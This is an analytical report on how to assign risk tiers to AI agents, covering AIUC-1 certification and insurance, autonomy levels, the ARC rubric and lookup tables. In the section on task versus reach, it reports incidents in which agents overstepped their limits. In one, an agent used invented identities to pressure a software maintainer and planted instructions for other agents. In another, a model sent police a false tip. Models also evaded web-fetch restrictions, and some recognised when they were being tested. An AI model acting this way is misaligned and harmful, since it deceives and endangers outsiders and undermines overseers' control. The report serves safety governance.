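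The vendor also picks the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, an established report on a service company's general controls. AIUC-1 is somewhat better protected because a vendor that finds a lenient auditor still has to undergo AIUC's tests. The auditor's independence is less clear, since Sensiba says companies work with their auditor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. This saves time, but an auditor who has told a client how to close a gap may be reluctant to conclude later that it is still open.

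AIUC accredits these auditors itself. By contrast, accredited certification bodies issue certificates for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for such oversight, arguing that current approaches to AI audit standards are insufficient and can even be harmful.

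Most importantly, AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser, crediting Zack Korman with the argument, says this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC has a similar reason to be generous, because a company that fails may not come back or buy insurance.

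Sensiba says that AIUC developed AIUC-1 with MITRE (a US research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory, and that more than 250 security leaders back it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, lists JP Morgan and Salesforce among the members. A bank's involvement helps, because a bank that uses agents bears some of the losses when they fail. But Salesforce sells agents, so the consortium does not represent only buyers. Advising AIUC on its requirements also does not give members the power to overturn a certificate or remove a careless auditor.

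### What the insurer stands to lose

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders also reply that AIUC loses money if it certifies and insures a dangerous agent that then causes damage. The rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated.

AIUC has encouraging precedents. The newsletter Why You Should Join compares it to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety listings helped reduce fires from early electrical wiring, and to crash-test ratings for cars. Car insurers fund one of the two American bodies that publish those ratings. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on AIUC's latest funding round, goes further, writing that "the premium becomes the audit". On this view, an insurer that has to price leaks and manipulated agents will discipline companies faster than a government framework can.

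Insurance could also provide a record of how often things go wrong, which safety engineers lack when they assess agents. An insurer with thousands of policies would learn which kinds of agents cause losses, how large the losses are and which safeguards reduce them. It could then charge more for a refund agent with a $5 million limit than for one with a $500 limit, even though both have the same certificate. The premium would act as a kind of risk tier. Other people would benefit only if the insurer published its data or prices, and a young market has few claims to learn from.

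The insurer's motive is limited by what the policy pays. Suppose that a deeper test costs $50,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If the failure would cause $20 million of harm, the test is worth

0.01 × $20,000,000 = $200,000 a year.

But if the policy pays at most $2 million, the insurer saves only

0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000 a year,

so it has no financial reason to pay for the test. The other $18 million falls on the company, its customers or strangers. Exclusions have the same effect. An insurer that excludes a type of harm no longer needs to care how often it happens, which is why Neely tells chief executives to ask what the underwriter left out.

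Some harms never lead to a claim. An applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects may never find out, and a policy that covers only the company's own losses pays that person nothing. Insurance is also optional. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary standard that "can be paired with" insurance. If a certified company doesn't buy a policy, AIUC risks its reputation but no insurance payout. Even with a policy, AIUC's stake depends on how much of the loss it passes on to other insurers.

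The founders' reply is therefore most convincing for ordinary losses that companies notice and claim for, such as regular wrong refunds. It is weak for rare disasters that exceed the policy limit and for harm to people who can't easily claim. A buyer who wants to rely on AIUC's motive should ask whether the agent is insured, up to what amount, and who pays.

### The accountants' offering and a scheme with tiers

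In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC launched a joint product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because each covers something the other misses. AIUC-1 is meant to catch a refund agent that gives in to adversarial prompts, while SOC 2 is meant to catch a vendor whose former employees still have working passwords to its servers. The partnership also connects AIUC to AICPA, a professional body with much more experience of supervising auditors. But it would answer the objection about accreditation only if AICPA also supervised the AIUC-1 half of the work. Adding SOC 2 to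 AIUC-1 also doesn't produce a risk tier, because SOC 2 doesn't grade systems by the harm they could do.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets companies add an AIUC-1 certificate to their entry in its public registry. In March 2026 it also drafted its own scheme for agents, with tiers for self-assessment, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. AIUC-1, with its yearly audit and quarterly tests, would fall between the second and third tiers.

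A buyer can at least learn from these tiers who looked at the agent and how often, which a single certificate may obscure. But the tiers measure assurance rather than danger, so a meeting-room assistant could have continuous monitoring while an agent that pays out millions has only its vendor's self-assessment. To prevent that, somebody has to score what each agent could do and require a matching minimum tier.

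## Scoring an agent: autonomy levels and the ARC rubric

To match scrutiny to danger, assessors first have to grade the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by how much they involve their users. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the nonprofit Responsible AI Institute, combines that autonomy grade with scores for twelve properties to assign a risk tier.

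### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent and one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
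| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks which literature to explore | Give feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or reject, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five rows. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as the developer's choice, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step.

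An agent with a high autonomy level may still have little power to do harm, as with the Fermat agents. For example, an agent may run all day without supervision but be able to call only a calculator.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and found that most span more than one level. ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone sets up an agent, and at level 5 once a database change can start the agent without anyone's approval.

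### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Stating a maximum makes sense for products that can operate at several levels. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

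To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, though minor changes might need only a quick review.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to succeed. This partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A clumsy agent that needs constant correction would get a low level even if nothing in its design makes it stop before a risky step.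 An issuer would learn more by giving the agent a chance to do something consequential and seeing whether it asks first.

Feng and colleagues also point out that two agents at different autonomy levels can be about equally dangerous. For example, a level 4 agent that can earn money once its user clicks a simple approval poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself. A company might worry less about the level 4 agent because it fails to earn money alone.

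*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% did. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, approval of single actions looks like weak protection. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they pay more attention when it consults them about the whole task, though many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

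Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that Feng's levels give no systematic way to think about the consequences of granting a particular level. Zheng and colleagues all work at ExxonMobil, and their method is for companies that classify their own agents. The company first establishes what an agent is capable of, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. An agent that saves changes to a code repository can have more freedom than one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because engineers can undo the changes to the code. To judge risk, Zheng and colleagues rely on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires and tell other companies to use their own.

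### Twelve scores and one tier

ARC supplies a questionnaire of this kind. The owner of an agent chooses one of Feng's five levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The scores and the level determine the tier:

| Tier | How an agent gets there | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
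| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| 3, high | Any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the board |

An autonomy level of 3 or 4 can also raise a borderline agent from the low tier to the medium tier. A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

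Under the rules as written, an agent's tier is the highest of its twelve scores, unless its autonomy level raises the tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana write that the average helps to separate the low tier from the medium one, but it can't, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a single 2 is already enough for the medium tier.

### Two agents, scored again

The paper scores a typical agent of each of seven types. Two of them are a decision-support agent, which might advise doctors or bank staff, and a transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments and claims:

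| Dimension | What scores a 3 | Decision support | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 1 |
| System reach | Third-party systems or several domains | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Effects on the whole enterprise or the public | 2 | 1 |
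| Persistence | Long-term memory | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 | 1 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or extremely valuable data | 3 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Harm from combining data across sessions | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Many tools or external routes for data to leave | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 17 | 15 |

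The decision-support agent averages 17 ÷ 12 = 1.42, but its single 3, for data sensitivity, puts it in the high tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana intend this, because some of these agents work with medical or financial records and an average would not reflect that.

The transaction agent averages 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 and lands in the medium tier. Its score of 1 for action authority is hard to defend. The rubric reserves a 1 for agents that are "read-only or advisory", while the paper says that companies use transaction agents to execute purchases and payments. If the agent gets a 3 instead, its total becomes

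15 − 1 + 3 = 17,

which gives the same average as the decision-support agent and the same high tier. The company would then need third-party validation, which ARC doesn't list for the medium tier.

The score for persistence is doubtful too. The paper says these agents can use account history from earlier sessions, but a score of 2 means memory that lasts one session. Liu, Saxena and Asthana call their scores illustrative and warn that extra functions could easily move a transaction agent up. They may have been thinking of an agent that prepares payments for someone else to release. ARC has a separate checklist of risk factors that includes processing financial transactions, but ticking that box changes the recommended controls, not the tier.

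The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* is stricter. It says a "helpful assistant" that executes transactions across several internal systems without human review is not low-risk, however its documentation describes it. A medium tier doesn't strictly contradict that, but a score of 1 for action authority fits it poorly.

The bank's refund agent would also be hard to score because the rubric doesn't specify transaction amounts. The agent executes transactions, but only up to $500, so a scorer who wanted a lower tier could argue that it doesn't have "full" authority. If the scorer does give it a 3, it ends up in the same tier as an agent with a $5 million limit.

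### How far scorers agree

Liu, Saxena and Asthana acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and have tried to limit this with detailed definitions. They report no test in which several people scored the same agent. Safety analysts disagreed widely in the car workshop described earlier, and results from scales closer to ARC's are mixed. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored AI security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and within one step in 96.7%. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers used a five-step scale to grade how much 20 people had delegated to AI. They agreed exactly on half of the people and never differed by more than one step.

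A one-step difference would hardly matter if ARC used the average, because it moves the average by only 0.08. But if a 3 replaces a 2 in an agent with no other 3, the tier changes. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on six dimensions, and a scorer has a 10% chance of giving each of them a 3 instead. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent lands in the high tier by mistake is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

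An agent that deserves several 3s is less likely to be rated too low, because the scorer would have to miss all of them.

Clear definitions can produce much better agreement. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers sorted developers' answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI into five levels, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers all read the same answers, while people who score an agent may have seen different documents, which can matter more than how they read the rubric.

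In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate from 0 to 7 how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the models saw different evidence. Naik and colleagues could not settle on a level for 12 of the 30 agents because the models had not seen the necessary files.

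The two assessors of security controls disagreed mainly when a document described a safeguard but they had nothing concrete to inspect. They settled doubtful cases by assuming the weaker safeguard. ARC could adopt a similar rule. Whoever scores action authority would check what the agent's payment account permits and choose the higher score if that remained unclear. Under Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, departments benefit from not knowing an answer.

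Liu, Saxena and Asthana also caution that ARC provides only a snapshot of an agent and may soon become outdated as new kinds of agents appear. They recommend rescoring an agent after any significant change, such as a new integration or access to more data. The Responsible AI Institute describes how companies gradually relax confirmation requirements and connect new systems, until an agent has little in common with the cautious pilot they assessed. It advises them to decide beforehand which changes require a new classification, before anyone is under pressure to argue that nothing important has changed. A company could reclassify an agent whenever one of the twelve scores might rise, but it would also have to list increases in limits such as the maximum refund, which need not change any score.

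### A high tier for most agents

Liu, Saxena and Asthana expect some readers to find ARC too strict, because a single 3 is enough for the high tier and this might discourage useful products. They cite ambient voice technology, software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. They credit it with large gains in efficiency, and Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails, which will help their products survive once AI rules become binding.

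The paper's scores support the point about offsetting. Physical agents, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, score 3 for autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility. Yet they average only 1.92, below the 2.08 of software agents that call outside tools. A scheme based on averages would therefore treat a surgical robot as safer than one of these software agents.

But the reply holds only if every 3 marks something dangerous in itself, and some don't. Long-term memory scores a 3, so an assistant that remembers which meeting room each employee prefers would share a tier with the surgical robot. Because they operate at autonomy level 5, the unsupervised calculator agent and the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox would also need third-party validation. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, think a closed environment may justify level 5.

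The low tier is almost empty. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Only one of them leads to the low tier and 4,095 lead to the medium tier, so more than 99% lead to the high tier. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but none of the seven examples is in the low tier either; four are in the high tier and three in the medium tier. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next few lines is in the medium tier, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. According to the paper's own guide to coding assistants, such a tool should be in the low tier.

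When most agents fall into the same tier, a company can't use that tier to decide where to send its few examiners. If a company had 70 agents in the same proportions as the seven examples, 40 of them would need third-party validation. The company might well buy superficial reviews, or start giving 2s where the rubric calls for 3s. Strictness is easier to justify for audit logs and kill switches, which a company can add to many agents at modest cost. For third-party validation, the company could at least start with the agents that have the most 3s. The physical agent has four and the decision-support agent only one.

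### Owners who score their own agents

ARC is meant for agents that an organisation has built itself, so the scorer will often work for the organisation that wants to use the agent. This is reasonable for internal planning, because the owner knows the agent's permissions best. But the score also determines whether an outsider validates the agent. A team that wrongly gives its payment agent a 1 for action authority may avoid the check that would have caught the error. Similarly, a low safety integrity level calls for a less independent assessor.

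The Responsible AI Institute tells companies on its website that "We reviewed it internally" is not a defensible answer when an AI system affects customers or patients. It offers its members an independent assessment and a badge under the same TrustX brand.

Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* describes a programme, launched in June 2026, that brings the twelve dimensions to banks whose agents can initiate payments. U.S. Bank and NatWest are founding members. The programme is meant to provide sandbox tests of how agents behave, including under attack, along with openly licensed scoring rules and public examples of scored systems. A public example of a payment agent that scored 3 for action authority would be especially useful, because a bank that gave its own agent a 1 would then have to explain the difference.

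## Which properties of an agent should set its tier

ARC scores twelve properties of an agent, while aircraft engineers grade software by a single one, the worst effect of its failure. The schemes also differ in what happens when somebody gives a system wider powers, as Boeing did with MCAS:

| Scheme | What sets the level or tier | If the system gets wider powers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk graph (IEC 61508) | Consequence, exposure, avoidance, demand rate | The level can rise |
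| Cars (ISO 26262) | Severity, exposure, controllability | The level can rise |
| Aircraft software | Worst effect of a failure | The level can rise |
| Common Criteria | The vendor's choice, or a profile | No change |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the intended purpose | No change while the purpose stays the same |
| New York City | Weight of the output in a hiring decision | No change |
| Canada | Answers about impact, data, technology and the decision, less a deduction for safeguards | The level can rise |
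| AI Assurance Levels | Recommended minimum depends on how advanced the developer is | No change |
| AIUC-1 | No tiers | More requirements may apply |
| ARC | Highest of twelve scores, and the autonomy level | The tier can rise |

The main dispute about tiers for agents is whether to start from the damage a failure could do or from what people use the system for. Safety engineers start from the damage, so giving an agent wider powers can raise its level. Lawmakers in Brussels and New York started from the use.

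### Task or reach

One argument for rating an agent by its task is that agents mostly do what people ask. A tax adviser's research agent with open internet access could harass strangers, but it will spend nearly all its time looking up tax rules. A manager can also state the task in one sentence, while listing everything the agent could affect may take days.

Several incidents in 2026 count against this approach. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network and gave them open internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer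 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of that model's 43.

In the same month, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form, and the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions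 had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

An assessor who looked only at the tasks would have put both agents in a low tier, since one was solving an exercise and the other was producing examples. Checking their reach would have shown that both could contact strangers.

An agent can do damage while keeping to its task. Anthropic reports that in earlier security exercises, its models broke into the systems of real organisations while working only on the assigned exercise. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it switched on. Assessors should therefore test which systems an agent can reach, because the people who set it up may be wrong.

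These cases show that giving an agent a harmless task does not confine it to that task if it is able to do other things. They do not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. The false tip did little harm because the police system flagged it as spam.

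Clearer instructions might not have prevented the trouble, though defenders of the task can argue that they would have. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation at AISI and edited the summary that the agent uses to keep track of its earlier work. When they added 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. An order in the user's own prompt might work better than one in a summary, but a control that fails in 12% of runs is too weak to justify a lower tier.

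An agent's tier should be based first on what the agent can reach. A narrow task should lower the tier only if a control the agent cannot change holds it to that task, such as a firewall that allows only listed websites.

The task should still be able to raise a tier. A hiring agent that can only write a ranked list of applicants has almost no reach, yet applicants can miss out on jobs because a manager acts on the list. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses would work well as a minimum for such cases. Difficult tasks also deserve caution, because AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible ones push models towards solutions that break the rules.

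### Whether everything ends up in the top tier

Critics can reply that nearly every useful agent has a browser, an inbox or a code repository, and that anything with open internet access could in theory harm anyone. If reach sets the tier, nearly every agent may end up in the top tier, as already happens under ARC.

An agent's reach determines only which things could go wrong, so somebody still has to grade how serious the worst of them would be. For example, an agent that can read every page of a public encyclopedia has broad access but cannot damage any of the pages.

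The owner can also shorten the list. The tax adviser loses little by limiting the research agent to official websites and blocking it from submitting forms. This lowers the agent's tier only if the scheme is based on reach, so a task-based scheme gives the adviser no reason to do it. Anthropic and AISI both made similar changes after their incidents. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

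A restriction should count towards an agent's tier only after someone has tried to get around it. The same Anthropic report describes Claude using link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool, and reaching data that an organisation had restricted to paying customers or people with an access token. An examiner who read only the settings would have missed both.

The critics are right about general-purpose assistants that can write to anyone and visit any site. Many of these will stay in the top tier, and a company with hundreds of them would have to rank them by the worst loss each could cause. But light scrutiny doesn't seem appropriate for an agent that can message anyone in the company's name.

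### Eight candidates and four tests

A property is useful for setting a tier if it tracks harm, if an outsider can observe it, if the owner would find it hard to misreport, and if it stays the same when the developer updates the agent. No candidate passes all four tests without conditions:

| Property | Does it track harm? | Can an outsider observe it? | Is it hard to misreport? | Does it survive an update? |
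|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | Partly, from permissions and limits | Only if tied to those limits | Yes, unless powers change |
| People and systems affected | Yes | Mostly | Fairly | Yes, but it grows with use |
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes, by attempting a recovery | Only with such a drill | Mostly |
| Reach | It sets the upper limit | Yes, from settings and tests | Yes, if the examiner sees the settings | Mostly |
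| Real chance of human intervention | Yes | Only by testing staff | No | No |
| Exposure to hostile input | Yes, through probability | Yes, by listing what the agent reads | Fairly | Yes, until someone adds a source |
| Copies failing alike | Yes, it multiplies harm | Only within one company | Fairly | Often not |
| Uncertainty about behaviour | Loosely | Only by testing | No | No |

If an agent's tier depends on the severity of the harm it could cause, its owner can understate the worst loss. An examiner can check the owner's figure against something concrete, such as the daily limit on the agent's payment account. Counts of the people affected also tend to leave out strangers. The software maintainer and the Philadelphia police, for example, had no connection with the tests that reached them.

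Reversibility matters partly because it determines which kind of oversight is good enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An audit at the end of the week may be enough for wrongly booked meeting rooms, because someone can rebook them, but it comes too late for a leaked medical record. A company that says it can undo an agent's mistakes should have to prove it by restoring a system from its backups while the examiner watches.

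Companies can easily overstate how quickly they would intervene, so response time should be measured from the harmful action to when somebody stops the agent. AISI's security team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Anthropic's model sent the false tip on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A company can measure its response time only if it keeps records. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, the report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that the software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records companies need to monitor them.

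Hostile input is text from outsiders that may contain instructions for the agent. An examiner can list the sources, such as e-mails, CVs, web pages and error logs. Other people's agents now belong on that list too, because in the July incident an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where strangers' coding assistants might follow them. An agent can therefore receive hostile input even if all its users are honest.

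Copies of an agent multiply the harm if they fail in the same way. Ten thousand copies that each lose $50 through the same bug cost $500,000. Using models from different suppliers may protect a company less than it expects. In the recreated incident, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked. All seven faced versions of one situation, so they may not fail alike elsewhere, but a company should still test a second model before counting it as an independent check on the first.

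Uncertainty about behaviour is the hardest property to score. The same six models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. An assessor therefore learns little from asking a model what it would do. Good test results are ambiguous too. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected they were testing its alignment. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes a more basic difficulty: defining good behaviour in open-ended settings is harder than measuring a skill.

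A company that scored its own uncertainty would have an incentive to call it low. It would be safer to leave uncertainty unscored and use it to decide which safeguards count. A company would get no credit for a safeguard that nobody has tested with the model now in use.

### Capability, autonomy and Partnership on AI's proposal

Capability should not have its own score. The false tip came from a small model, since filling in a web form takes no special skill. Capability matters when it extends an agent's reach. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. A weaker model with the same browser might never have found them. An assessor should therefore score reach by what an agent can get into as well as what its owner has granted, and that score will already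 reflect the model's skill.

Autonomy is more contentious. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. This is true, all else being equal, but an autonomous agent that can call only a calculator is still harmless. Autonomy removes the chance for a person to intervene and lets an agent do more before anyone checks its work. A scheme that already scores human intervention would count the same danger twice if it also raised the tier for autonomy.

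In September 2025 Partnership on AI proposed a shorter list for deciding how much real-time failure detection an agent needs. It wrote that the risk from an agent's failures depends on the stakes of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's "architectural affordances", which include its autonomy, its memory and the flexibility of its tools. It also warned that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users or miss critical failures. These are good reasons to grade agents before deciding how much to monitor them.

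Singapore's official guidance is similar. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends that organisations consider which data and systems an agent can access, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible.

Both documents are right to include stakes and reversibility. Affordances work less well as a single factor because they affect risk in different ways. Flexible tools widen what an agent can affect, autonomy makes it less likely that someone will intervene, and memory matters mostly when it holds sensitive data or carries a hostile instruction from one session to the next. An assessor who gives all three one combined score can't tell from it which one the company should fix.

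### One server agent under three rules

Suppose a company has an agent administer its 300 servers. In the first month the agent proposes about 400 commands a day. A separate gateway program holds the administrator password and runs each command only after an employee approves it. In the second month the gateway runs commands without waiting for approval. A bad command could delete the customers' orders on every server. The agent can't reach the nightly backups, so the company would permanently lose at most one day of orders.

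On a scale from 1 to 3, an assessor might score the two versions like this:

| Property | Reason | Proposes | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Loss of up to a day's orders | 3 | 3 |
| People and systems affected | All customers and all servers | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Backups restore everything but the last day | 2 | 2 |
| Human intervention | An employee approves each command, later nobody does | 2 | 3 |
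| Hostile input | The agent reads logs that contain outsiders' text | 2 | 2 |
| Copies failing alike | There is one agent | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Two weeks of tests with this model | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 15 | 16 |

The table has no row for reach because the first two scores follow from it. Uncertainty is included only so that all three rules use the same information.

A highest-score rule puts both versions in the high tier, because each has at least one 3. Averaging gives 15 ÷ 7 = 2.14 for the first version and 16 ÷ 7 = 2.29 for the second, so both are in the medium tier if that tier runs from 1.5 to 2.5. Under either rule, the company can stop checking 400 commands a day without changing the agent's tier.

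A lookup table lists combinations and gives the tier for each. A small one could combine the worst loss with whether anything would stop it:

| Worst loss within reach | A tested check would stop it | No tested check |
|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Low | Low |
| Large but reversible, or small but permanent | Low | Medium |
| Large and permanent | Medium | High |

Losing a day of every customer's orders would be a large and permanent harm. The agent therefore belongs in the medium tier while it only proposes commands, if the approval step passes a test, and in the high tier once it starts executing them.

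It might well fail that test. An employee who does nothing else for eight hours has 480 ÷ 400 = 1.2 minutes per command. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the server agent proposes one dangerous command in 1,000, that makes 0.4 a day, and at the same rejection rate

0.4 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.35

would still get through each day, or about one every three days. A professional who is responsible for the servers may be more careful than a paid tester. As at the bank, the company can find out by planting harmless fakes in the queue. If the employee approves most of them, the agent belongs in the high tier from the first month.

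Under the highest-score rule, mild properties can't offset a dangerous one, as ARC intends. But once one score reaches 3, no other score can change the tier, so a company can't lower it by building a good approval step. An average reflects every score, but a company can lower it by adding harmless properties to the assessment. If it added three that each score 1, the executing agent's average would fall to 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9 even though the agent hadn't changed.

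The people who write a lookup table can decide what each combination of scores means. For instance, they can decide that a tested check lowers the tier by one step, but never to the low tier if the agent could cause a permanent disaster. They have to keep the table small, because eight properties with three scores each would require 3⁸ = 6,561 entries, and nobody could defend them all. In the table above, the other properties affect the tier through the two that remain. The company adds up the losses from all copies before choosing a row, and a check counts as tested only if it withstood hostile input with the current model. The table still needs a definition of "large", preferably in money or numbers of people, and an owner whose estimate is just above that line will be tempted to lower it.

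For agents, a small lookup table is the best of the three. An organisation that has not yet tested any of its safeguards could reasonably use a highest-score rule instead, since all its agents would be in the table's right-hand column anyway.

The company could also let the agent execute commands without putting it in the high tier. Suppose the gateway accepted only 40 routine operations, such as restarting a service, and an examiner failed to get anything else past it. The worst loss would be an outage of a few hours, which is large but reversible, so the agent would be in the medium tier even with no one approving its commands. The gateway would need thorough examination, like the Fermat agents' sandbox.

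### What exactly gets the tier

A tier could apply to a model, an agent product, a deployment or a single action. The model is too broad a unit, because the same model can run both harmless and dangerous agents. The July incident also involved configurations that AISI says are not commercially available. A tier for the product has a similar weakness, because the vendor of a server agent doesn't know whether its customer keeps separate backups.

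Stakes and reversibility are properties of actions, so grading each action separately would rightly treat restarting a server differently from deleting a database. But it could miss an attack made up of ordinary steps. The agent in the July incident opened an account, posted a comment and proposed a code change, all of which are routine on a site for programmers. Grading single actions would also invite tier gaming, because an owner could split one dangerous operation into ten mild ones.

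The tier therefore applies to the deployment, which is the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, and the people and safeguards around it, as used by one organisation for one purpose. Within a deployment, the organisation can still set different controls for different actions, such as requiring approval for deletions but not for restarts.

Two deployments need a joint assessment if one can influence the other. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used those accounts. A company with a harmless reporting agent and a powerful server agent should check whether the first can write anything that the second reads.

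### When to assign the tier again

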